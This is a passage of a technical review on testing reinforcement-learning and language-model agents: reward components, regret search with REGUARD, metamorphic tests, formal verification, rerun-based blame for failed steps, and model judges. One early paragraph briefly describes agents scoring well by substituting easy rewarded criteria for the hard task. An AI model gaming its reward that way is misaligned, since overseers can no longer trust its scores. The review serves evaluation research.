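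The study supports the modest conclusion that internal signals can reveal problems sooner and help explain them. It does not identify individual wrong actions. The recorded actions of the CAGE defenders are better evidence that a high score can hide such actions.

### What the reward can still reveal

Developers can get much more out of the reward than a single average.

The simplest step is to keep the reward for every action instead of only the total. In the streaming example, this would show which chunk stalled, though the choice that drained the buffer may have come several chunks earlier. Developers can also add penalties for particular mistakes. *Avalon-M1* deducts points for text in which an agent wrote a tool call incorrectly or made a call that returned an error. Such penalties locate only the mistakes that somebody anticipated, so a correctly written command that deletes the wrong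 table would incur neither penalty.

Separating the components of the reward can show why a score changed. In CAGE 4, the simulator deducts one point from the defenders' score for every Restore command, even if it discards the command because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. Rice and colleagues turned off the check that stops a defender called H-MARL from sending Restore commands while it is busy. Its score fell by 146 points, even though the actions carried out on the network were identical at every step. An analyst who saw only the total would have concluded that the network was much worse defended. The same penalty made up 41% of KEEP's total loss and about four-fifths of the gap between KEEP and H-MARL.

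Reward components also show when an agent has replaced a difficult task with an easy one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a medical assistant whose reward adds up separate criteria. Reminding the patient to drink water can add as much to the total as correctly deciding how urgent the case is, so two answers with the same total may differ greatly in value. But the components cover only what the designers chose to measure. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that two agents can have identical accuracy even though one searches for evidence and the other guesses from memory.

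Inspecting only the worst episodes narrows the search for rare faults. The fault that lowers the return by 50 points once in 1,000 episodes should occur about ten times in 10,000. If returns follow a bell curve, about 67 of those 10,000 episodes score at least 50 points below average. About five of the 67 contain the fault, and the other 62 scored low by chance. Inspecting 67 episodes is far better than inspecting all 10,000, but it misses the other five or so faults, which happened in episodes that would otherwise have scored above average.

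The ranking of two rewards can also reverse in the worst cases. In one of the simulators that Bates and colleagues used, agents trained with a simple reward for a clean network had an average of 1.29 compromised machines per step, against 1.41 for agents trained with the standard, more complicated reward. In the worst 5% of cases, the agents with the simple reward had 3.11, against 2.02 for the others. Bates and colleagues generally recommend the simple reward, but an operator who cares most about disasters might well prefer the standard one here. These figures describe whole episodes, so they don't show which action made an episode bad.

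A sudden drop in estimated value can help locate a bad action. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 60, the agent earns 1.85 on the next chunk, and the critic then predicts only 20 for the rest of the video. Ignoring the discount, the expected return is now about 38 points lower than first predicted, so that chunk is worth checking. The cause may still be a failing connection, or an earlier action whose effect is only now visible. A mistake that the agent always makes produces no drop.

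### What a detector needs besides reward

Claypoole and colleagues could judge a Restore wasteful because they had a record of each machine's actual state and a rule for when the less drastic action would have worked, neither of which the reward supplied. Every detector needs some standard like this from outside the reward.

One option is to try another policy or another action under the same conditions and compare the results. This can prove that a better result was possible, and it removes much of the noise from luck and difficult conditions. A written rule, such as "do not slow down when the network is clear", can catch an error the first time it appears, but somebody has to think of the rule. People can instead label examples of bad behaviour, which helps when they can recognise a mistake more easily than they can define it. A model that predicts the consequences of each available action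 can flag a risky action that happened to turn out well, as long as its probabilities are roughly right.

Any of these might let a tester recognise the one-in-1,000 fault when it occurs. The tester would then need about 3,000 episodes to find it, instead of 640,000.

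## How can testing find situations in which the agent acts badly?

Ordinary use may take a long time to produce a rare failure, so testers search for failures deliberately. A program runs the agent under different sets of conditions and keeps the sets in which the agent does worst. Which sets it keeps depends on how it measures the agent's performance.

### Low reward or high regret?

Searching for low reward tends to find situations where no action would do well, such as the 0.1 Mbps connection where even Pensieve's best choice causes a long stall. Searching for high regret means looking for the largest gap in reward between the agent and a better policy under the same conditions, so it finds avoidable failures, such as staying at 1.85 Mbps on a 10 Mbps connection.

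The conditions also have to be possible. Many attacks on neural networks alter the network's inputs directly. Hè and colleagues point out that such an attack could give the congestion controller Sage inputs that indicate full use and massive packet loss on an uncongested link, which no real link can produce. A search that varies the link itself avoids this problem, because the agent's inputs then come from the link's actual behaviour.

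### A two-level search

Hè and colleagues built a system called REGUARD that looks for the sequence of conditions, e, with the highest regret:

maximise over e: J(best reference policy; e) − J(agent; e)

where J is the expected return under those conditions. The operator first limits the search to realistic sequences, for example by capping packet loss at 0.01%. REGUARD then works on two levels:

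1. On the outer level, a second agent, also trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the conditions one step at a time. For Pensieve it sets the bandwidth for each chunk, for Sage the link's bandwidth, loss and delay, and for the load balancer Park the arrival time and size of each job.
2. On the inner level, REGUARD runs the controller and its reference policies through the same sequence. Each has its own queues or buffer, so they cannot disturb one another.
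3. The return of the best reference minus that of the controller is the regret, and the outer agent receives it as its reward.

For Sage, the reference is the best of three hand-written controllers (BBR, CUBIC and NewReno). For Park, it is the best of three simple rules, which send each job to the server that would finish it first, the server with the shortest queue, or the fastest server. For Pensieve, REGUARD tries every combination of bitrates for the next few chunks and takes the best. Five chunks have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, while a whole video has about 2 × 10³⁷.

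#### What the guarantee covers

Any regret that REGUARD measures is a lower bound on the worst case, since the controller really did lose that much in at least one scenario. Hè and colleagues also prove an upper bound:

worst-case regret ≤ regret found + ε + δ

Here ε is how far the outer search falls short of the highest regret it could have found, and δ is how far the reference policy falls below the best policy in the reference class in the worst scenario. If the search finds a regret of 50, with ε = 5 and δ = 10, the worst-case regret is between 50 and 65.

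In practice nobody knows ε, because calculating it would require knowing the worst case. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove their search agent achieves any particular ε. The meaning of δ also depends on the reference class. If the class for Sage contains only BBR, CUBIC and NewReno, then REGUARD tries every member and δ is zero, apart from measurement noise. But the bound then covers only what Sage loses compared with those three, and its loss compared with a better controller might be much larger.

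### How large were the failures?

REGUARD found larger gaps than any of the four other search methods in the comparison:

| Controller | Normal conditions | Best other search | REGUARD | Gap closed by first set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (log scale) | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 | 85.0% |
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% | 79.1% |

The paper's summary gives losses of 43% to 64% for all three controllers, but that range fits only Park and Sage.

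These results support searching for regret less clearly than one might expect, because the range of conditions and the quality of the search matter at least as much as the target. On Pensieve, the rival method by Gilad and colleagues, which looks for conditions that lower the controller's performance, found a gap of only 1.19, barely above normal. Genet, which looks for a gap to a reference policy much as REGUARD does, reached only 1.21. Random conditions did far better than either, at 4.00.

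Pensieve's score also shows that a regret search can lead to situations in which the connection has nearly failed. The scale appears to be a base-10 logarithm, so 4.84 corresponds to about 69,000 points. A video that plays at top quality throughout scores 206, so nearly all of the gap must come from stalling. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve requested a chunk at 4.3 Mbps over a connection of 0.001 Mbps. That download takes nearly five hours, and even the lowest bitrate takes 20 minutes. Pensieve's choice was clearly worse, but no viewer would have waited for either. The reward subtracts 4.3 points for every second of stalling, without limit, so the search finds the most regret when there is almost no bandwidth. An operator could prevent this by setting a minimum bandwidth.

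### What were the controllers doing wrong?

The Park agent's failure is the easiest to understand. In one stretch of 107 decisions, a few bursts of large jobs arrived among many small ones. The agent sent 97.3% of the smallest jobs to slow servers, and 86.5% of them to one slow server, Server 1. A rule that picks the server that would finish each job earliest sent 81.1% of the same jobs to fast servers.

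These percentages are less precise than they sound because there were only about 74 such jobs, 72 of which Park sent to slow servers. But the pattern held across all the scenarios REGUARD found for Park. Server 1 received 76.3% of all jobs, compared with 5.6% in normal conditions, and at least one fast server was idle at 98.0% of decisions.

Even keeping the fast servers free for large jobs would hardly justify leaving them idle while a queue built up at Server 1. Park also had the information it needed, since it observes an estimate of the load on every server. These actions were therefore wrong in the sense used here, not just unlucky.

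Sage's problem was slow recovery. A sender's congestion window is the limit on how much data it can have in transit. In one scenario, the link's speed dropped repeatedly from 150 Mbps to 5 Mbps. When the longest slow spell ended, BBR's window passed 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to pass 100. In another, a fast link occasionally lost packets, and Sage reacted so strongly that its throughput was 94% below BBR's.

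When bandwidth was scarce, Pensieve chose bitrates that were too high (1.2 Mbps or more) in 10.4% of its decisions, compared with 0.04% for the reference.

### Turning failures into rules

REGUARD also uses the comparisons to correct the controller while it runs, without retraining it. It labels each state in the recorded runs "back off" if the reference did better there by acting less aggressively, "push harder" if it did better by acting more aggressively, and "abstain" otherwise. A second program then searches for simple conditions that predict the label. These conditions are based on percentiles of normal operation, so "low buffer" might mean a buffer in the lowest 10% of normal values.

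One of the resulting rules limits Pensieve to less than 0.75 Mbps if the buffer is low, a recent download was among the slowest, its delay was among the longest, and the next chunk is large. A rule for Park flags a small job when Server 1 is backed up and a particular fast server has room. When a rule applies, REGUARD moves Sage's action by a fixed step, or has Pensieve or Park take its highest-ranked choice among the options still allowed. When no rule applies, the controller acts as usual.

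The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of the gap in the hardest scenarios. REGUARD then searched again for failures of the protected controller, added them to its data and relearned the rules from scratch. After three rounds, the gap that a new search could find fell from 63.8% to 3.8% for Sage and from 4.84 to 1.24 for Pensieve. For Park, which started at 33.5% in this experiment, it fell to 2.4%.

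The first rules reduced the gap in normal conditions by 19% for Pensieve, 33% for Sage and 36% for Park. Retraining the controllers on difficult scenarios instead widened that gap, by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about 15-fold for Sage. An 81% increase would raise Park's gap only from 0.3% to about 0.5%, but Sage's would rise from 1.7% to about 25%.

The rules worked less consistently on failures that other methods had found. They closed 90% to 99% of Sage's gap in two sets of these failures, but only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's in scenarios from a method called Indago. Rules learned from one search may therefore not protect against every failure.

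#### Which states count as risky?

The labels depend on REGUARD identifying the states where the controller went wrong. According to the text of the paper, a state is risky if the whole episode had high regret and the reference also did better from that state. But the printed formula contains only the first condition:

risky(sₜ) = 1 if J(reference; e) − J(agent; e) ≥ threshold

The right-hand side does not depend on the state sₜ, so the formula, applied literally, would mark all 48 decisions in a video as risky because of one bad choice. Comparing actions presumably narrows this down, but a high-regret episode alone does not show which action caused the loss.

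### Where regret can mislead

The reference for Pensieve uses the bandwidth of the next few chunks, which Pensieve doesn't have. In the earlier example, staying at 4.3 Mbps with a 5% chance of a ten-second stall was the better choice on average. If the stall happens, though, the reference would have dropped to 1.85 Mbps, so the regret is 38.1 points even though the agent's decision was right when it was made. A regret search is much more likely than ordinary testing to produce such cases, because it chooses the conditions and can pick the unlucky 5% every time.

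Pensieve often chose high bitrates after several slow downloads in a row, so bad luck probably doesn't explain most of its errors. To check a particular case, a tester could keep everything up to the decision fixed, sample many plausible futures, and compare the average result of each bitrate.

The references for Sage and Park have no information about the future. But REGUARD selects the best of the three after the run, which gives them a smaller advantage from hindsight.

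The search can also make the opposite error and miss a real failure. Suppose that on some link BBR, CUBIC and NewReno all use 40% of the capacity, Sage uses 42%, and 90% was achievable. Sage's regret is then negative, so the search moves on. The search misses any failure that the controller shares with all of its references, and any harm that the reward leaves out.

Unfairness to other traffic is one such harm. Sage's score has no term for it, and Hè and colleagues leave it to future work. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarmGen, which searches for this harm directly by looking for network settings where different congestion controllers interfere with each other. Its 300 experiments found levels of harm similar to those from a systematic sweep of 3,500.

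### Comparing the agent with itself

A tester without a good reference policy can use the agent's own behaviour as the standard. In metamorphic testing, the tester needs to know only how the result should change when the input changes, not the correct result for any input. For example, an agent that solves a hard task should also solve an easier version of it. If it fails the easier version, its success on the hard one is good evidence that the failure was avoidable.

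Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, describe a testing tool that supports this method and tried it on an agent trained to balance a pole in the Cartpole task. They compared starting positions that the agent could handle with easier ones where the pole leaned less. The agent failed in more than 100 of the easier cases. The count alone doesn't show how serious this is, because the failure rate depends on how many pairs they tried.

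The method assumes that the easier case really is easier. Suppose a pole leans three degrees to the right and is swinging back to the left. Setting it upright without changing its speed makes the task harder, even though the angle is smaller, because the agent has less room to stop the pole before it falls to the left. Some failures in such a test could therefore be false alarms, unless the pole starts nearly at rest or the tester also reduces its speed.

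Passing these tests is also only weak evidence that an agent is correct. Gross and colleagues note that satisfying the relations is necessary for a correct agent but not sufficient. For example, an agent that fails both the hard case and the easy one doesn't violate the relation.

The same idea would suit network controllers. If one connection is at least as fast as another at every moment, a streaming agent's video shouldn't stall for longer on the faster one. A tester could check this on thousands of recorded connections without knowing the ideal bitrate for any of them.

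### Searching for faults that people define

Earlier work mostly searched for episodes that broke a written rule. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes functional faults, where the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, where it earns too little reward. A functional fault can occur without a reward fault. For example, a self-driving car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and earn more reward.

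Their method, STARLA, searches for functional faults with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising candidates. The candidates are whole episodes. STARLA prefers those with

- a low reward,
- a high probability of a fault, as predicted by a model trained on earlier episodes,
- actions about which the agent was nearly undecided.

One testing method splices two episodes together at points where the agent values its options similarly, or changes one state slightly and runs the agent from there. It then replays the best candidate episodes to check that the agent really behaves as it does in those episodes.

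In the Cartpole test, a fault meant the cart ran off its track. STARLA found 2,367 faulty episodes on average, and random testing with the same number of runs found 1,789. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, a fault meant crossing the left border. STARLA found 466 faulty episodes on average there, and random testing found 390. These comparisons don't count STARLA's initial random episodes as part of its runs. When Zolfagharian and colleagues counted them, its lead fell from 32% to 25% in Cartpole and from 19% to 11% in Mountain Car.

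The faults in these tests were also common. About a third of the 5,441 random episodes in Cartpole were faulty, as were 13% of those in Mountain Car. If a fault occurred only once in 1,000 episodes, STARLA's initial 1,500 random episodes would contain one or two examples, far too few to train a model to predict it. STARLA can add episodes from the agent's training, when it failed more often, but a partly trained agent may fail for different reasons.

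If the agent departs from the planned episode during a replay, STARLA shows it the planned state instead of the actual one. Zolfagharian and colleagues found that the two states were usually similar and argue that real sensors are imprecise anyway, but some of the replayed episodes might never occur without this substitution.

STARLA's results can also help describe when the agent fails. Simple decision trees separated faulty episodes from non-faulty ones with a median precision of 98.75% in Cartpole and 96.25% in Mountain Car. According to one Cartpole rule, an episode is likely to be faulty if the cart gets close to the right edge while the pole leans far to the right. At that point the agent has to push the cart further right to keep the pole from falling, so its mistake probably came earlier.

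#### A hundred faults or one?

A search that counts faults can easily find the same one over and over. To avoid this, *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) searches for failures that differ in how the agent behaves. In one task, Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft. The paper divides the agent's possible behaviours into a 50 × 50 grid, according to where the craft first touches the ground and how fast it is falling. A method called MAP-Elites keeps the lowest-scoring test in each cell and makes small changes to the tests it has kept, to try to fill new cells.

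With 5,000 tests per task, MAP-Elites found up to 206% more faults than random testing in Lunar Lander, 30% more with a walking robot and up to 12% more with a simulated taxi. Novelty Search, which looks for new behaviour and ignores the score, was less reliable. It found 56% more faults than random testing with the robot but 23% fewer with the taxi.

The results for diversity were mixed. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with faulty behaviour than random testing did, but there was no clear difference in the other two tasks. The final positions of the failed landers were up to 30% closer together than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. A tester could count these failures as many faults or as one, depending on what they want to repair.

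### Proving that a fault cannot occur

An agent that passes many tests may still fail the next one. Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a given range makes the agent break a rule. The verifier treats the neural network as a set of equations and either finds an input that makes the agent break the rule or proves that none exists.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues applied this to controllers for congestion, video streaming and job scheduling in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021). They used their tool, whiRL, to show that the controllers met some natural requirements and to find scenarios in which the controllers violated others. One violation was Aurora's mistake of slowing down on a clear network.

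The first whiRL searched for violations within a limited number of steps, so it could rarely prove anything about an agent that runs indefinitely. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added a method called k-induction to whiRL 2.0. The verifier proved within seconds that, on a clear network, Aurora never makes two decisions in a row without speeding up, whatever happened before. Aurora therefore can't run forever on a clear network without speeding up. The verifier also proved, in about four and a half hours, that Aurora never makes five decisions in a row without slowing down when conditions stay poor.

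These proofs are weaker than they may sound, because an agent that repeatedly slowed down by 10% and then sped up by 1% would satisfy the first property while its sending rate fell towards zero. Amir and colleagues therefore also calculated a limit on how much Aurora can slow down in a single step on a clear network. They found it by using the verifier to check whether a given decrease was possible, and narrowing the range after each check.

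They also trained several copies of Aurora that earned similar rewards and looked for poor conditions in which each copy failed to slow down. Some copies failed only when the highest recent ratio of packets sent to packets received was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended instead on how large the ratios were. The copies' average rewards did not show this difference.

#### Using proofs during training

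A verifier's yes-or-no answer helps little in training, because an agent that has almost fixed a fault gets the same answer as one that has made no progress. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), later renamed *Canopy*, measures how far the agent is from satisfying a property and includes that distance in the agent's reward.

Researchers tested Orca, a congestion controller that can make CUBIC's window up to four times larger or smaller. Orca sometimes kept the window below 50 packets on a nearly clear link when CUBIC suggested more than 100. Errors of up to 5% in the measured delay could also make Orca waste much of a link that it otherwise used well.

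The verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates a range that contains every possible output. If that range lies inside the allowed range, the agent satisfies the property for all of those inputs. If not, the check is inconclusive, because the calculated range may be wider than the true one. For example, suppose two units inside a network both output x, which is between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each unit's range calculates a range from −1 to 1.

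Agents trained this way had up to 78% lower 95th-percentile queueing delay than Orca, with similar use of the link. The proofs covered large parts of the input range but not all of it. They also concern single decisions, for example that the agent doesn't enlarge its window after a period of long delays, and don't show how those decisions will affect the network.

#### Why not prove everything?

A full proof would cover the agent and the network together. Hè and colleagues list what the model would have to include for a controller like Sage:

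- how the neural network turns observations into a sending rate,
- how that rate changes the amount of data in transit and the length of the queue,
- how the queue causes loss and delay,
- how these feed into the next observation,
- how bandwidth, distance and other traffic affect all of this.

The proofs for Aurora left most of this out. The model required successive observations to overlap correctly and stay within the stated conditions, but it did not simulate a queue. A successful proof is therefore stronger, because it holds however the queue behaves, but a violation is less conclusive, because it may involve a series of observations that no real link would produce.

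The work also grows very quickly with the number of decisions. Aurora's network has 48 hidden units, each either active or inactive for a given input, so one decision allows up to 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, combinations. A proof about five decisions needs five linked copies of the network, with up to 2²⁴⁰ combinations. Verifiers can rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but Aurora's network is tiny, and a video involves 48 decisions. Sage has a larger network that interacts with the Linux operating system over hundreds of round trips. Hè and colleagues consider a full proof for it intractable, so REGUARD runs the controller instead of modelling it.

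## How can the action that caused a failure be identified?

After a failure, the last action is the obvious suspect. But it is often blameless, because by then no action would have helped.

Suppose Pensieve, the video streaming agent, has 12 seconds of video in its buffer on a 1 Mbps connection. It requests a four-second chunk at 2.85 Mbps, which takes 11.4 seconds to download and leaves 4.6 seconds in the buffer. Then the connection drops to 0.1 Mbps. The next chunk takes 12 seconds even at the lowest bitrate, so the video stalls for at least 7.4 seconds whatever Pensieve does. If it had requested the earlier chunk at 0.75 Mbps, it would have had 13 seconds in the buffer, enough to play through the 12-second download.

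The earlier choice therefore contributed to the stall, but it was wrong only if a connection failure was likely enough, given the data Pensieve had at the time.

### The point of no return

Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states, s₁ to sₙ, that ends in an unsafe state. The agent has two actions in each state, but both lead to the next one, so it cannot avoid the unsafe state once it enters s₁. The catastrophic mistake was therefore the action that took it into s₁, although only the final step looks dangerous. According to *Trial without Error* (2017), the critical error in the video game Pong can come hundreds of frames before the agent loses the point.

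The gap can be just as long for language-model agents. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people marked the earliest decisive error in 1,140 failed runs. The error came a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and in 28.4% of runs it came more than 100 steps before the end.

Let V(hₜ) be the probability that a run succeeds if the agent continues from hₜ, the run's history up to step t. The point of no return is the earliest step from which V stays at or below a small threshold ε, such as 15%.

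In a stricter version, no policy could still succeed. Shperberg and colleagues mean this version when they suggest running a simulator backwards to find the action that made the accident unavoidable. The two versions can differ a lot, because a better agent may easily win from a position that another agent always loses.

### Rerunning from intermediate states

A tester can measure V directly:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's memory to what they were after step t.
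2. Let the agent continue many times, with new random draws, and count the successes.
3. Do the same for other steps and look for the step where the success rate falls.

The drop at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). In a failed run, the drops add up to the success rate at the start, so each step can receive a share of the loss. A negative drop is a partial recovery.

If the environment is deterministic, the drop equals the negative of the action's advantage. Otherwise, it also includes the effect of chance, as when Pensieve's connection failed. The tester can separate the two by repeating the action from the same state and averaging the results.

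#### An example with sampling error

Suppose a programming agent fails a task after 40 steps, and we rerun it from five points:

| Rerun from | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| After step 10 | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| After step 11 | 7 of 32 | 22% |
| After step 20 | 5 of 32 | 16% |
| After step 28 | 0 of 24 | 0% |

The largest drop is at step 11, long before the run ended. A success rate p measured from K reruns has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K), which is about 0.09 after step 10 and 0.07 after step 11. The drop of 0.31 has a standard error of 0.11, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.54. We can be fairly confident that step 11 lowered the chance of success, but we can't be confident by how much. With only eight reruns at each point, the standard error of the drop would be 0.23, and a drop of this size could easily be due to chance.

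All 24 reruns started after step 28 failed. If the true success rate were 15%, all 24 would fail only 2% of the time, so failure was almost certainly unavoidable by then.

Searching many steps makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the true success rate stays at 50% throughout, and we do eight reruns at each of 16 points. Between each point and the next, the measured success rate has a 23% chance of dropping by 25 percentage points or more. We should therefore expect about three such drops across the 15 gaps, even though no step lowered the true rate. The tester should check the largest drop with new reruns before blaming a step.

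### What do reruns of language-model agents show?

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied this method to a language model that repairs software. They gave it 150 real programming problems, with eight attempts at each and up to 100 steps per attempt. It solved 77 of the problems in all eight attempts and 28 in none. They could learn little from these problems about where a run went wrong, so they studied 47 failed runs on problems that the model solved in two to six of its eight attempts.

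They started with eight reruns at regular intervals, then searched the largest drops more closely and added reruns there. This took an average of 331 reruns per failed run, including 55 used only to test other methods.

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop in the success rate accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the decline was more gradual. The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run, usually before the agent had edited any code, and the point of no return followed a median of six steps later. In one run, the success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when the agent searched for the wrong part of a plotting library. The search was harmless, but the agent had settled on a wrong explanation of the bug.

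#### How close did model judges come?

A cheaper method is to have another language model read the run and name the first mistake. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to do this, using instructions from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In the plotting example, three judges chose step 17 and the fourth chose step 49, so they were 11 and 43 steps late. Across all 47 runs, their answers fell as follows:

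| Judge's answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After the largest drop, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |
| "No mistake" | 26 |

For 66% of the steps the judges chose, the measured success rate did not fall. The two newest judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

The judges did poorly, but the measurements are also uncertain. In simulations based on the measured curves, the rerun method found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. Even a perfect judge might therefore have matched only about 50 of the 188 answers, still far more than 7. The reruns can also miss small drops. With 16 reruns on each side, they would show no drop about a third of the time when the true rate drops from 30% to 20%.

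A more basic problem is that a drop in success rate compares an action with what the agent usually does, so it can understate a mistake the agent often makes. Suppose the agent adopts a hopeless idea in 19 of 20 reruns from some state. Its success rate from that state is at most 5%, so adopting the idea can lower it by at most 5 percentage points. A judge who marks that step as a mistake may well be right, despite the small drop.

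The measured drops were more useful for deciding when to restart. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting when a new attempt looked clearly better than continuing would raise the success rate on these problems from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a judge's chosen step would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. They then made 240 real restarts, and 39% succeeded, compared with 26% for continuing.

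### Trying a different action

Reruns with new random draws don't work for every agent. For example, a network controller with its randomness switched off fails the same way in every rerun under the same network conditions, so the tester has to change either the conditions or an action.

A tester could replay the same connection in Pensieve's simulator, changing one of the 48 choices at a time to each of the other five bitrates. The 240 reruns would take less than 80 seconds and show which changes prevent the stall on that connection. But whether the original choice was wrong depends on how well it does on average over other plausible futures.

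Testing risky actions takes many more reruns. To be 95% confident that an action's chance of a severe loss is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 reruns with no such loss.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used changed actions to test how well language models diagnose failures. The failed agents had been doing office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds. For each failure, a model proposed one replacement action at one step, and the agent then continued by itself. The score was

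repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

with five reruns for each. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the new action and once with the original, the repair is 60 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the model would get credit for successes that the agent would have achieved anyway on a second try.

The best of 13 models had an average repair score of 51.3 points over 62 failures, and there were five failures that no model could repair. When Canale and Soulis made a strong model replace the last action, its score fell by 17.1 points. They also cite an earlier finding that always blaming the last step matches 67% to 96% of the labels in existing tests, but does little better than chance on failures where reruns confirmed the decisive step. A high score on labelled examples may therefore come from a rule as naive as this one.

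A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the original mistake, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. If an agent misreads a refund policy at step 10 and issues the refund at step 40, replacing the action at step 39 with one that opens the right policy could fix the run.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for changes to several actions at once. After a simulated car crash, for example, the program looks for a similar sequence of actions that would have avoided it. Moving into the left lane would not have helped if another car was there. The program tests each candidate sequence in the original traffic and in other possible traffic, so that it doesn't recommend one that worked only by luck. It favours sequences that change few actions, and recent ones. This makes the advice easier to follow, but the program may suggest a last-second swerve instead of driving more slowly earlier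 on.

#### Is the restored state really the same?

All these methods depend on restoring the state accurately. Shen and colleagues could replay only 74% of the runs they tried, because in the others some commands produced different output the second time.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe a less obvious error, which is to save an environment's state without the position of its random number generator. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each saved state behaved identically to one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the generator's position, all 24 matched the original run.

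The error did not change the final result of any run in their test, and it matters less when a tester only wants an average over many random futures. But it is a serious problem when a tester changes one action and attributes every later difference to it, so the tester should first rerun the original action and check that the result matches the original run.

### Ranking decisions by their importance

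The methods above start from a particular failure. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) instead look for the policy decisions that matter most across many runs. They adapted a debugging method that looks for lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones.

The tester chooses a simple default action, such as repeating the previous action. Whenever the agent reaches a new state, the program randomly picks either the policy's action or the default, and the agent uses that choice in that state for the rest of the run. Each run counts as a success if its reward exceeds a chosen threshold. A state is important if runs that keep the policy's action there succeed more often than runs that use the default.

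Suppose 1,000 runs visit each of three states, and half of them use the default there. One of the paper's four formulas, Tarantula, then gives these scores if it is applied to successes:

| State | Successes with the policy's action | Successes with the default | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.77 |
| B | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0.50 |
| C | 150 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 0.26 |

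For state A, the calculation is (400/550) / (400/550 + 100/450), where 400/550 is the share of successful runs that kept the policy's action and 100/450 is the same share among failed runs. The formulas printed in the paper measure association with failure, which would reverse the ranking, so success and failure presumably need to be swapped in them.

To test their rankings, Pouget and colleagues kept the policy's action only in the highest-ranked states and used the default action in the rest. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the agent recovered 90% of its original performance by using its own actions in 31% of states. With randomly chosen states, it needed 65%. Results varied across video games. In Demon Attack, 20% of states were enough, but the agent spent 98% of its time in them. In six games, the simplified policy never recovered 90% of the original performance.

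#### Does important mean wrong?

Importance measures how much the policy's action improves on the default. In state A, the most important of the three, the policy's action is much better than the default, but it would still be wrong if a third action succeeded in 490 of 500 runs.

The clearest evidence of a wrong action is at the bottom of the ranking. In state C, the agent does much better when it takes the default action instead of the one its policy chooses. The congestion controller Aurora has a habit of slowing down on a clear network. If its default were to keep its current sending rate, this habit should also appear at the bottom of the ranking, and a tester who looked only at the most important decisions would miss it.

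Pouget and colleagues found that, among the 10% of Cartpole states ranked most important, a good policy and a bad one chose the same action 80% of the time. The policies differed mostly in less important states.

The ranking also depends on the default. If the default in Cartpole is always to push right, decisions look more important when the pole leans left, because pushing right would then make it fall. A default of repeating the previous action treats both sides equally.

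### Labelling mistakes and training against them

In Carmel and Katz's method, an expert labels pairs of states and actions as desirable or undesirable. A program then learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that predicts the label. The agent trains again, receiving a lower reward whenever the tree classifies its action as undesirable.

They tried it on three agents, each with one kind of mistake:

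- Aurora lowered its sending rate although latency was low and the ratio of packets sent to packets received had been below 1.2 in all ten recent readings.
- A traffic-light controller gave a green light to empty lanes while cars filled the two segments nearest the junction in another lane.
- An agent playing Snake, in which a snake has to reach apples without hitting a wall or its own tail, was heading for an apple and turned away with no obstacle nearby.

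The penalty multiplies a positive reward by a factor α below 1 and divides a negative reward by α. With α at 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1, and a reward of −10 becomes −100. A reward of zero stays zero, so a mistake on such a step is not penalised. Carmel and Katz trained several agents for each of five to nine values of α.

| | Aurora | Traffic lights | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable pairs | 11,000 | 14,000 | 3,500 |
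| Desirable pairs | 11,000 | 82,000 | 18,000 |
| Depth of tree | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Accuracy of tree | over 99.5% | over 99% | 99.92% |
| Reduction in mistakes | about 60% | 89.4% | about 93% |
| Effect on reward | same or higher | higher | about 1.5% lower |
| Extra training time | up to 38% | about 11% per episode | about 1% |

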